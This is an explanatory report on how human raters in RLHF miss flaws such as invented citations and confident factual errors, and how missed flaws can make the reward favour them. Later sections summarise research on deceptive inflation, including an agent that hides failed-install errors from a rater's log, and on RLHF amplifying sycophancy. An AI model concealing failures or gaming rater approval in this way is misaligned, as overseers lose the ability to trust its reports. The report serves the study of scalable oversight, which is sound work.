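Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021), in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*, examined the language and speech tasks open to new workers on Mechanical Turk during one week in August 2021. One researcher judged the instructions for all 56 tasks and found 15 (27%) faulty. (*DialCrowd 2.0*, by Huynh, Chiang and colleagues (2022), gives 28%, apparently by adding up rounded percentages.) Twelve of the 15 sets of instructions were incomplete, with definitions or examples for only some of the categories. Two didn't help with the actual task, and one was vague.

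In a broader audit, *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024) collected 227 sets of guidelines from papers published between 2020 and 2022. The guidelines were for judging computer-generated text, which is close to what raters do in RLHF. Trained students found at least one defect in 77% of them, most often an ambiguous description of the task or an unclear rating scale. The checklist also covered matters such as privacy and bias, so the gap between 27% and 77% partly reflects stricter marking.

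One item on the checklist, assumed prior knowledge, is close to the curse of knowledge. The researchers' example is instructions that tell raters to use Doccano, an annotation program, without explaining how it works. This defect was more common in the published guidelines than in a comparison set written by the language model GPT-3.5. The difference doesn't establish that people with a real study in mind forget what others don't know, because GPT-3.5 was writing for no particular study and so had less background to leave unexplained.

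Workers rate instructions more favorably. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) showed workers screenshots of 135 live tasks from different designers, and the average score for vocabulary, order and description of the data was 4.10 out of 5. Workers in the study by Gadiraju and colleagues rated 7,100 tasks at 3.77 out of 5 for clarity. These ratings are evidence against the idea that most designers write badly. Wu and Quinn had expected lower scores, and suggest that designers who get poor results leave the site, so mostly competent ones remain.

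Reading a screenshot is also easier than doing the task. Someone who misunderstands an instruction may still find it clear, and "Is there a dog in this image?" would surely score well for vocabulary even if workers misunderstood it. Workers also complete tasks they know they don't understand. Of the 100 workers Gadiraju and colleagues surveyed, about 27% said they finish more than half of the unclear tasks they come across. The designer then receives a full set of answers and may not know that anyone was confused.

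### Why adding detail or examples can fail

Wu and Quinn tested whether standard advice on instructions improves results. Workers had to extract information from a picture and enter it in a set format, including a shortened web address. Wu and Quinn collected seven rules from guides for task designers, then made one version of the task that broke all seven and seven versions that each followed a single rule. Fifteen workers did each version.

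Workers were not significantly more accurate with any of the seven versions than with the version that broke every rule. With groups this small, a difference had to exceed 32 percentage points to be significant, and the version that named the tools to use differed by 30. That version did significantly better than the one that explained how the designer would accept or reject work. Workers' common mistake was failing to shorten the web address, so telling them how or showing them an example helped, while tidier formatting did little. A developer would need to know where raters go wrong before she could write instructions that help them.

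Longer instructions also put workers off. The version that explained the acceptance criteria was 199 words long, while the others averaged about 91. The share of workers who took the task after seeing that version was 45 percentage points lower than for the version that broke every rule. Raters under contract to an AI company can't turn down a task as easily, but they can skim long instructions.

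Examples also have a drawback, at least when workers write text, because workers tend to copy their wording. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 collections of test questions for language models. Designers had given workers instructions with a few sample questions, and on average 73% of the samples in a collection followed the same simple word pattern. Workers reproduced these patterns in about 60% of the questions they wrote. In one collection about the duration of events, every sample began with "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although "for how much time" or "what is the duration of" would have worked as well. When the researchers gathered questions for two of the collections without showing workers any samples, the patterns became much rarer, which is good evidence that the samples had caused them.

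The narrowing affected the models too. Smaller models trained only on questions that followed the pattern scored an average of 56 out of 100 on similar test questions and 42 on the rest. For larger models the gap was only about 4 points.

Raters judge text and don't write it, so examples may not narrow their attention the way they narrow a writer's. The workers who correctly labelled stuffed toys after reading about robots generalised from an example. Effort might explain the difference, because copying the form of a sample question saves a writer some thinking, whereas labelling a toy correctly takes no longer than labelling it wrongly. Looking for flaws does take effort, so if the guidelines illustrate false statements only with invented details in summaries, a rater might check the summaries and skip the references, though the experiments don't test this.

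### A guideline for invented citations

Guidelines for raters differ widely across recent papers on feedback for language models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) asks raters to rank two responses by strength of preference and to flag unsuitable prompts, such as ones containing real personal information. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models for Chinese, adds rules and detailed examples for particular prompts. It also requires raters to highlight the faulty passages in a response. The highlights let a developer see whether raters noticed a flaw, which a preference alone wouldn't reveal. Neither paper compares its guidelines with alternatives, so they can't show how much the added detail helps.

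*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, gave people open instructions, asking only which response they preferred overall. When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same response 68% of the time. Open instructions make sense when a developer wants to learn people's tastes, which may waver however she words the question, but less so when she already knows of a flaw that she wants raters to penalise.

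The developer from the opening of this report is in that position. The guideline, pilot and revision that follow are invented for illustration. Knowing that the model makes up references, she first writes:

> Prefer the more accurate answer. Penalise hallucinated citations.

She tries this on five raters, with a few pairs of answers about a drug's side effects. One rater thinks "hallucinated" refers to a side effect of the drug. Another clicks on a link, lands on a journal's home page and accepts the citation. A third finds the article but with a different year, and doesn't know whether that counts. The remaining two check nothing, because the references look professional. The developer decides what she wants in each case and rewrites the line:

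> Some answers cite articles that do not exist, often with plausible authors and a real journal. Spend up to two minutes searching for the full title of each cited article. If you cannot find the article, tick "not found". If it exists but the year or page number is wrong, tick "minor error". Prefer an answer with no "not found" citations, even if the other is more detailed. Do not mark an answer down for having no citations.

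The opening sentence gives raters the fact that the developer knew and they didn't. The rest has them search instead of relying on them to notice, so they don't need a feel for what a fake reference looks like. Raters still won't know what to do with a real article that doesn't support the claim, and they may now pay less attention to errors outside the citations.

The revision is also expensive. If each pair of answers contains four citations, checking them could take eight minutes. For 10,000 pairs, that comes to about 1,330 hours, or $20,000 at $15 an hour. That may be reason enough to keep the short version.

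### Haste, cost and undecided criteria

Faulty instructions don't by themselves show that the writer suffers from the curse of knowledge. Pradhan and colleagues list several reasons for ambiguity, and only one is that the designer finds the task obvious. The designer may also have been in a hurry, may not know the subject well, or may not have decided what she wants.

The audits give some support to haste and thrift as explanations for poor instructions. Huynh and colleagues think that designers post tasks quickly because they want quick results. They had workers' reports of pay for 54 tasks, and 44% of these paid less than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. A buyer who saves on wages may also spend less on writing instructions. Leaving out detail can be sensible, since many workers in Wu and Quinn's experiment turned down the tasks with the longest instructions.

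Undecided criteria are less likely to explain the faults in the experiment by Gaikwad and colleagues, because the designers had the intended results in front of them. Ignorance played a part in the dog tasks, where the researchers missed the second meaning of "toy dog" because they didn't know something that the worker did. This is nearly the reverse of the curse of knowledge.

A designer who rushes will probably leave gaps throughout the instructions, along with bad grammar and broken buttons, while one under the curse of knowledge should write carefully but omit points that seem obvious to her. Incomplete instructions, the most common fault that Huynh and colleagues found, could have either cause. A better way to distinguish them would be to have designers write down, before the pilot, how well they expect workers to understand the instructions, since a designer who knows her draft is rough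 should expect some workers to misread it.

Published accounts of pilots are seldom this specific. Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju (2023), in *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, reviewed 171 papers that reported pilots with online workers. Three-quarters mention the pilot only in passing, and just 14 give work on the instructions as a reason for it. In one of those 14, Vertanen and Kristensson report that the "exact instructions we gave workers evolved over the course of several pilot experiments", but they don't explain what the workers had misunderstood.

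## Measurements of how many errors raters catch

Raters may miss errors even when clear instructions tell them what to look for. To measure the detection rate $d$, which many papers call recall, researchers compare raters' marks with marks from a reference source on the same outputs. Most also report precision, the share of raters' marks that were right, because a rater could achieve perfect recall by marking every output.

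Suppose a reference source finds invented citations in 40 of 200 answers. Raters mark 15 answers, 12 of which are among the 40, so they catch 30% of the flawed answers and raise three false alarms. A researcher who compared only the totals would divide 15 by 40 and get a detection rate of 37.5%. Totals therefore give only an upper bound on $d$, because they include false alarms as well as correct catches.

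### Factual errors in a confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, listed ten types of error that an answer to almost any request should avoid, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for these errors, while other workers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less, so a developer who collects only overall preferences gets a weak signal about both.

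That experiment relied on crowdworkers' marks as the record of errors, so it couldn't show which errors they had missed. In a further experiment, the researchers labelled 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. They also varied the tone of the outputs, with hidden instructions telling the models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. They compared their marks with the crowdworkers' for six types of error, excluding refusals. The table gives the share of outputs that each group marked for two of the six types.

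| Tone | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated prompt: crowdworkers | Misstated prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

In the normal tone, crowdworkers marked factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did (4.3 divided by 20.3, or 21%). Some of those marks may be false alarms, so the crowdworkers caught at most 21% of the errors the researchers found. The same calculation gives at most 9% for assertive answers and 57% for cautious ones. Ranking the three tones by the crowdworkers' marks also reverses the researchers' order. The crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. A developer who chose a tone by counting raters' marks would therefore choose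 the one that the researchers judged least accurate. Long words and technical terms, by contrast, made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

The figures for misstated prompts are more surprising, because the prompt was on the screen for comparison. In the normal tone, crowdworkers marked misstatements only a third as often as the researchers did. They evidently miss many flaws that they could see, and the curse of knowledge is probably strongest for flaws of this kind. A developer with the projection weight of 0.40 from the picture experiment would expect raters to catch 60% of misstatements, but they catch 33% at most.

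Inattention doesn't explain the misses. In the experiment with 900 texts, the researchers mixed in responses to the wrong prompt, and workers rated these below the response shown beside them more than 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues don't report this figure for the experiment on tone, but they ran it in much the same way.

Workers can read attentively and still lack the time to check facts. They were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of answers at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read both answers and look for seven types of error in each, so they had about 12 seconds per judgment, including reading. The 97% therefore establishes only that the raters were reading, though a developer might take it as evidence that they were reliable.

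The exact rates are now out of date because the answers came from 2023 models such as Llama 2 and Falcon. The effect of tone may well last longer, because it depends more on readers than on models. Factors other than tone can also change $d$. An AI critic that points out errors can raise it, and training a model on raters' approval can lower it.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Hosking and colleagues suspected that raters would trust assertive answers too much. They wrote the instructions that set the answers' tone and then labelled the answers themselves, so they almost certainly recognised which ones were assertive. Someone who expects errors in a confident answer will probably search it harder, which would raise the researchers' error count for assertive answers, where the crowdworkers' count is lowest. The researchers concede that their labels are "not strictly an unbiased set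 of ratings". People who build a test also know what its errors look like, so the curse of knowledge may affect their view of which errors a careful rater should have caught.

The researchers varied the difficulty of the language as well as the tone, so the 300 labels are also split among five kinds of answer, with few for each. Their percentages fit 12 factual errors in 59 normal answers, 14 in 57 assertive ones and 6 in 48 cautious ones (these counts are inferred from the percentages and don't appear in the paper). The differences between tones in the researchers' own labels could therefore be chance. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers is better supported, because even allowing for the small sample, the most that crowdworkers could have caught in the normal tone is between about 13% and 36% of the errors.

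Labels are less reliable when they record the type of error as well as its presence. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had an AI model check other models' solutions to maths problems for one failing, in which a model notices a necessary detail and later drops or misuses it. Native speakers of eleven languages then judged 179 of the same solutions. Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The native speakers and the AI model agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (0.93), but barely more than chance on whether a wrong answer showed the failing (0.09).

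When a different group of native speakers judged the wrong answers again, the two groups agreed fairly well (0.66), which suggests the category is clear enough for people to apply. Beesetty then gave the inspector the same instructions as the people, which had a narrower definition and a different example, and its agreement with the later group rose to 0.64. So most of the disagreement between the inspector and the people came from the wording of the instructions.

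How many errors someone appears to miss depends on whose judgments are used as the reference. The inspector found the failing in 94 of 142 wrong answers, and the first group of native speakers marked 38 of those 94. With the inspector as the reference, their detection rate was 40%. The native speakers marked 52 answers in all, so with them as the reference, the inspector's detection rate was 73% (neither rate is in the paper). Similarly, a developer whose own definition of "misleading" is broader than the one in her guidelines would find that raters miss a lot, even if they apply the guidelines faithfully.

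An answer key can be wrong too. One of Beesetty's problems asks what percentage of some dogs have spots, and the English version says that one owner's 702 puppies all have them. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The key gives 89% in every language, although the correct answer to the translated problem is 11%. None of the twelve models was marked correct in those two languages, even though many of the solutions were correct for the problem as written. Beesetty found this mistake only by reading the items on which the inspector and the native speakers disagreed most.

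### Experts, crowds and pooled marks

A developer could use outside experts as the reference instead of herself. Whether experts catch more than lay raters depends on the task. In machine translation, Freitag and colleagues (2021) found that experts and crowdworkers rank the same systems differently. This suggests that crowdworkers are more likely to miss some kinds of error than others, or care less about them. If they missed the same proportion of every kind, they would score all the systems too generously but would tend to keep them in the right order.

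Experts may also look past the surface of a text more readily. In *SNAC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) studied language models' summaries of books and films, which read smoothly sentence by sentence but were often incoherent as stories. When crowdworkers gave each summary a single coherence score, the scores tracked the number of language errors, such as bad grammar and repetition, more closely than the number of gaps in the story. Abrupt changes of scene had almost no effect on the score, even though they were one of the main differences between the machine summaries and human ones. Goyal and colleagues point to a similar focus on grammar in a study by Clark and colleagues (2021) of whether people can tell human from machine text. They also cite that study for the view that people are unreliable judges of models as strong as GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

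Goyal and colleagues compared how three of the researchers, acting as experts, and eleven crowdworkers, trained on the experts' marks, identified specific errors in summaries. The experts agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers did about which sentences were incoherent (0.77 against 0.59 on a scale similar to kappa). Even the experts struggled with references to things the summary had never mentioned. Of the words that at least one expert marked for this reason, another expert marked only 27%. The figure for crowdworkers was 11%.

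Two studies of images suggest that expertise matters less. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, had 24 geoinformatics students search aerial photographs of the Negev desert for small solar panels. Six of the students had worked on professional labelling projects, for 22 months on average. They did no better than the rest by any measure, and giving them a double vote in their teams made the outlines of the panels less accurate. But with only six experienced students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Anyone can also learn to recognise a solar panel from a short briefing, which would not be enough to teach a lay rater to recognise a wrong drug dose.

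In every version of the search, the students missed real panels more often than they marked things that weren't panels. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues think people mark an object only when they feel sure of it. If raters of text do the same, an unmarked answer may contain an error that a rater suspected but didn't report.

The other study concerns COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. The pooled labels of eight crowdworkers covered more objects than the labels of any single expert. Pooling can therefore help a developer who can't afford experts, but the result depends on how she combines the labels. In the solar panel experiment, teams of three settled on their labels by majority vote or by reviewing one another's work. They raised fewer false alarms than individuals but did not find a significantly larger share of the panels.

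Majority voting can hide errors that some raters noticed. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected four judgments per output, took the more common answer and counted ties as half. If each worker independently notices 30% of factual errors, this rule records only about 22% of them, whereas counting every error that at least one worker marked would record 76%. So the crowdworkers in the experiment on tone may individually have noticed more than the table suggests. Goyal and colleagues kept every worker's marks for this reason, having seen that workers missed many errors but were usually right about what they marked.

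The more generous rule also produces more false alarms. If each worker wrongly marks 5% of sound answers, four workers together will mark about 19% of them. If the flaw is rare, most of the marked answers would then be sound, and the developer would need someone to recheck them.

### Flaws that raters catch and flaws they miss

Research on newer models confirms that raters catch some flaws far more often than others, a difference that an average detection rate hides. In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) planted errors in how an AI assistant uses what it knows about a user. In one scenario, a user first insists on an online-only arrangement but later prefers a hybrid one. An assistant that still recommends online-only is using real but outdated information. Two graduate students read the conversations from 100 such scenarios and judged a sound response and a flawed one for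 each, seeing one response at a time.

The table shows their results beside those of Goyal and colleagues' crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' percentages use the combined marks of two other workers as the reference, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

| Flaw | Share caught | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores a preference that applies | 94% | Liu and colleagues |
| Relies on an outdated preference or gives one the wrong weight | 81% | Liu and colleagues |
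| Uses information about the user that doesn't apply | 56% | Liu and colleagues |
| Brings in a character without introduction | 71% | Goyal and colleagues |
| Changes scene abruptly | 36% | Goyal and colleagues |
| Refers to something never mentioned | 17% | Goyal and colleagues |

The gap between 94% and 56% is too large to be chance, even for each student separately. When an assistant ignores a preference, the reader can point to the line in the conversation that it violated. A response that applies a preference too widely can look attentive, because everything it mentions really is in the conversation. To spot the flaw, the reader has to judge whether that information belongs in the response.

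Some of the missing 44% may be disagreement over that judgment. Liu and colleagues asked the same two students how much influence each piece of information should have on the response, without showing them the intended answer. After discussing their differences, the students matched the intended answer 86% of the time. Two other people checked the 100 responses meant to be flawed and found that 12 lacked the intended flaw, so the researchers rewrote them. Without this check, readers would have appeared to miss errors that weren't there. The 81% is also slightly inflated, because the researchers accepted either of two diagnoses as correct for those errors.

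AI evaluators tended to miss different flaws from the students. On the same 100 scenarios, the best of those with published results caught only 64% of the ignored preferences. It caught 70% of the cases in which information didn't apply, more than the students did, but it objected to 26% of the sound responses, compared with 5.5% for the students. A developer who uses such an evaluator as her reference source will therefore misjudge what her raters miss, by a different amount for each flaw.

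Unlike most raters, the students knew that some responses misused information about the user, and they had only that one question to answer. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could also compare the answer with text on the screen when they looked for misstated prompts, but they caught at most a third. The models, texts and errors were all different, but the long checklist and the three minutes probably explain some of the gap. The wording of the question also seems to matter, since Hosking and colleagues found that workers who had just checked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other workers' scores did.

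A new character is the easiest flaw to catch in the summaries because the unfamiliar name is on the page. A missing reference is harder to catch because a cooperative reader will fill the gap. One summary mentions "her husband's suicide" as if the reader already knew about it, and such a reader will assume it happened somewhere in the book and read on.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes readers filling gaps in the same way when judging 2025 chatbots. Three academics rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat over three rounds, and two colleagues analysed their ratings and comments. When an answer was fluent and well organised, the evaluators tended to smooth over its contradictions and treat speculation as reasonable elaboration. In one case, a user wanted to see the cherry blossom in Japan but could only travel in mid-May. LeChat suggested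 three blossom festivals, all out of season, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom would mostly be over. The evaluators seldom objected to misplaced material like this and often took extra detail as a sign of quality.

They also tended to find answers with more references more credible, even when the links were broken or had little to do with the question. The rater in the opening example made the same mistake.

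Oliveira and colleagues don't give detection rates, and with three evaluators from their own team they couldn't have given reliable ones. Some of their examples are also disputable. In one, they asked Gemini about a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly said so, then listed UNESCO's other work in the field. The analysts count the list as misleading speculation that all three evaluators missed, but the evaluators may have found it helpful.

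The analysts rated every answer themselves before looking at the evaluators' ratings, to guard against hindsight bias. But they had also written the questions, and for the last round they had built them around things that don't exist. They knew where the traps were, so rating the answers first could not put them in the evaluators' position.

Across these studies, people were best at catching flaws that make an answer look worse, such as bad grammar or a refusal, and violations of a specific requirement they had been asked to check. They were worst at catching flaws that make an answer look better or more complete, such as confident false statements, unnecessary references and personal details that don't apply. An invented citation also makes an answer look better, so raters probably catch it at a rate closer to the 21% ceiling for factual errors than to the 94% for ignored preferences, unless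 the guidelines tell them to look citations up and the pay allows time for it.

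## A calculation of what missed errors do to the reward signal

A missed error does not always teach a model to make more of them. Suppose raters compare an answer containing an invented citation with a clean one. If most raters overlook the citation and choose at random, the few who notice it still make the clean answer the more frequent choice. The reward favours the flawed answer only if the flaw also makes it more attractive. The simple model below is original to this report and quantifies both cases.

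### One clean answer and one flawed one

Suppose a rater compares two answers, and only one contains the flaw. With probability $d$, the detection rate, the rater notices the flaw and picks the clean answer. A rater who misses it picks the clean answer with probability $q$. If $q$ is 0.5, the flaw makes no difference to raters who miss it, and if $q$ is lower, they find the flawed answer more appealing. The overall chance that a rater picks the clean answer is

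$$P = d + (1-d)\,q$$

The Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to turn a difference in reward into the odds of a choice, also works in reverse. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns to score the clean answer above the flawed one by

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The developer with a projection weight of 0.5 expects raters to notice a flaw 65% of the time, but they actually notice it 30% of the time. She also assumes that the flaw itself doesn't appeal to raters. The top row of the table shows what she expects.

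| Detection rate $d$ | $q$ | Chance of picking the clean answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.825 | 1.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.44 | −0.24 |

If she only overestimates $d$, she loses more than half of the gap, but the clean answer still gets the higher reward. If she only overlooks the flaw's appeal, she loses less of the gap. The gap becomes negative only when she makes both mistakes, and the reward model then gives the flawed answer the higher score.

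The break-even detection rate is the one at which raters pick each answer half the time. Setting $P$ to 0.5 and solving for $d$ gives

$$d^* = \frac{0.5-q}{1-q}$$

At $q=0.2$, the reward favours the flaw if raters notice it less than 37.5% of the time. At $q=0.4$, the threshold falls to 17%.

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but the reward could favour the error even if its appeal were much weaker. The crowdworkers who checked answers for Hosking and colleagues caught at most 21% of factual errors in answers written in a normal tone. At that rate, the reward favours the error if raters who miss it pick the clean answer less than 37% of the time. The crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the errors in assertive answers, which raises the threshold to 45%. They were filling in a checklist, so their detection rates may differ from those of raters who compare two answers. The flaws that raters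 most often missed in such studies also tended to make an answer look better, so a low $d$ and a low $q$ probably go together.

A developer under the curse of knowledge may be unable to foresee the reversal. Her predicted detection rate, $w+(1-w)d$, cannot fall below $w$. With the weight of 0.40 from the picture experiment, she would predict a detection rate of 0.40 even for a flaw that nobody notices. That is above the break-even rate of 0.375, so she would expect the reward to penalize the flaw even if she knew exactly how appealing it was.

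### From the reward to the model's behaviour

How much a gap matters depends on how hard the developer trains the model against the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this training for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but its result holds for any unwanted feature. In the paper's idealised setting, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. $\beta$ is larger when the developer penalises the model less for drifting from its starting point.

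If all clean answers share one score and all flawed answers another, training multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by $e^{-\beta \times \text{gap}}$. Suppose 10% of answers are flawed before training and $\beta$ is 5. With the gap of 1.55 that the developer expects, about one answer in 20,000 is flawed after training. With a gap of 0.62, about one in 200 is flawed, which is a hundred times as many but still below the initial 10%. With a gap of −0.24, the share of flawed answers rises to 27%.

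Training amplifies a bias that is already in the reward, and Shapira and colleagues show that the change also depends on how common the flaw is to begin with. The change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the initial share of flawed answers, so a small reward for inventing citations will hardly affect a model that almost never invents them.

Flawed answers can become more common even when their average reward is lower than that of clean answers, because a few with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones, especially when $\beta$ is large. Suppose 90% of the invented citations are clumsy and raters notice them 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so convincing that nobody notices them. The average detection rate is 54%, well above break-even. At $q=0.2$, clumsy fakes score 0.75 below a clean answer, but convincing ones score 1.39 above it. If flawed answers again start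 at 10%, their share falls to 8% at $\beta=1$, but rises to 17% at $\beta=2$ and 92% at $\beta=5$, where almost all the fakes are convincing.

This depends on whether the reward model can tell a convincing fake from both a clumsy one and a real reference. If it gave all fakes the same score, the average detection rate would determine the outcome, and training would reduce fakes. Still, a developer who knows only that average can't rule out the worse result.

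Some developers sample several answers and keep the one with the highest reward score, instead of training against the reward. In the simple model with two scores, the size of the gap then doesn't matter. If the gap is even slightly negative, a flawed answer is kept whenever the sample contains one. At a starting rate of 10%, 81% of samples of 16 contain at least one flawed answer. In practice, answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so a tiny gap would matter less.

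### Why more raters may not help

To reduce missed errors, a developer might have five raters judge each pair and use the majority choice. If each rater independently picks the clean answer 44% of the time, the majority picks it only 39% of the time, and with 101 raters, about 11%. Adding raters makes the majority worse because each rater is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Training on the majority choices of five raters also widens the reward gap in favour of the flaw, from −0.24 to −0.45.

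Yet the same five raters have most of the information the developer needs. At a detection rate of 30%, at least one of them notices the flaw 83% of the time ($1-0.7^5$). If raters tick a box when they find an invented citation, the developer can count any tick as a win for the other answer and use the majority choice when there are no ticks. The clean answer then wins 84% of the time, and the gap becomes 1.67, slightly more than she originally expected. Acting on a single tick also lets in more false alarms, so someone would need to check the ticked citations.

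These figures assume that raters miss flaws independently. If all five raters notice a flaw or none do, someone notices it only 30% of the time, and the majority picks the clean answer 34% of the time. Partial overlap in what raters miss mostly affects the rule that needs only one rater to notice the flaw. Suppose each rater notices the flaw 50% of the time in half of the flawed answers and 10% of the time in the other half. At least one of the five then notices it 69% of the time instead of 83%, while the majority's figure barely changes, to 41%.

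Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar point about stress. They propose, but haven't yet tested, that distressing work shifts what raters prefer. If it shifts most raters in the same direction, averaging won't remove the bias even when the raters judge independently. Correlation between raters also leaves the developer with fewer independent judgments than she paid for.

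Checking whether raters agree with one another could make matters worse. On these pairs, a careful rater who always finds the fake citation would agree with the majority of five ordinary raters 39% of the time, while a rater who always picked the answer with the fake citation would agree 61% of the time. A developer who dropped raters for disagreeing with their peers would be more likely to drop the careful rater.

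### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters in the simple model either notice a flaw or don't. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who reason sensibly about what they can't see. Each rater observes part of what an AI system did, forms beliefs about the rest and tends to prefer the behaviour with the higher expected value under those beliefs. The developer runs ordinary RLHF, which assumes the rater saw everything.

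"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, given unlimited comparisons and observations that are fully determined by what happened. When this behaviour isn't actually the best, the trained system must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the trained system's performance more than they would the best system's, so the trained system looks better. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the trained system's performance less than they would the best system's, but the trained system performs worse to achieve this.

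One of their examples has an agent install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. An attempt to install CUDA earns 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log but loses a further $r$ points for the concealment. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater assigns probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure and the remaining $1 - p_H$ to the agent never having tried.

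To the rater, a hidden failure therefore looks like a loss of $p_H(5+r)$ points on average, and a visible failure is a loss of 5. Hiding errors looks better whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If the penalty for concealment is one point, the threshold is 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that a failure was left out of a silent log will still reward the concealment. This rater already knows about the trick and takes it into account, so telling raters that a flaw exists may not be enough. They also need a way to check whether it is present in a given case, such as the instruction to search for each cited title.

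Suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python package, and the normal log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A rater who doubts that the lack of output means success pushes the agent to print a long log that the rater doesn't want to read. Similarly, a developer who teaches raters to distrust any unsupported claim may end up with a model that pads its answers with references.

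### When the developer misjudges what raters believe

Lang and colleagues show that even a developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for those beliefs only in some cases. Two sets of values can differ and still lead a rater to make the same choices, because the rater can't see the outcomes on which they differ. They call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and more comparisons don't reduce it. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer can't tell from the rater's choices how much the rater would mind the suppression.

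The researchers tested the correction on simulated raters in four versions of the two examples. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three of them, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the rater's choices hadn't been enough to determine what the rater valued.

People don't form beliefs about every step that a complex system takes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe a rater's beliefs as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. The rater's score is the sum of these strengths multiplied by the value the rater places on each feature. In one of their examples the features are a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. A piece of code is valid but has a vulnerability that the rater misses:

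$$\text{true features} = (1,0,0,1), \qquad \text{believed features} = (0,0,0,1)$$

If the rater never detects a vulnerability, the scores contain no information about how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, so a reward that favours them fits the scores as well as one that punishes them. One more piece of code is enough to fix this if the rater notices the vulnerability in it and the developer knows which vulnerability the rater saw and which one the rater missed. In general, the rater must at least sometimes believe that each possible kind of flaw is present, but doesn't have to catch every case.

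Getting the rater's beliefs wrong undoes this. Suppose the rater values valid code at 3 points and a vulnerability at −5 (these values are not from the paper). The rater misses a vulnerability in valid code and gives the code a 3. A developer who thinks the rater saw it will conclude that the rater values a vulnerability at 0. If the rater then notices a vulnerability in other valid code and gives that code a −2, the two scores will seem to conflict. Holding the value of valid code at 3, the developer's best compromise is to value a vulnerability at −2.5, half the rater's actual value. The contradiction could alert her to her mistake, but in real ratings it would be easy to dismiss as noise.

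The same thing happens with detection rates. Suppose $d=0.30$, $q=0.2$, and 90% of the raters who notice an invented citation reject the answer. Raters then pick the clean answer 41% of the time. A developer who knows $q$ but believes $d$ is 0.65 will calculate that only 52% of the raters who noticed the citation rejected the answer. She will conclude that raters hardly mind invented citations, when most raters never noticed the citation.

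The developer can't tell from preferences alone which is true, because a low detection rate with strong dislike and a high detection rate with indifference produce the same 41%. Lang and colleagues cite Mindermann and Armstrong's proof of a more general result, that it is impossible to learn both what people value and how they choose from their choices alone, without further assumptions. She needs to measure $d$ separately.

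It is less clear how accurate that measurement has to be. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Lang and Forré show that a developer can also use a broader model of the rater, as long as it can reproduce everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. They do not yet have an equivalent result for models that are only roughly right.

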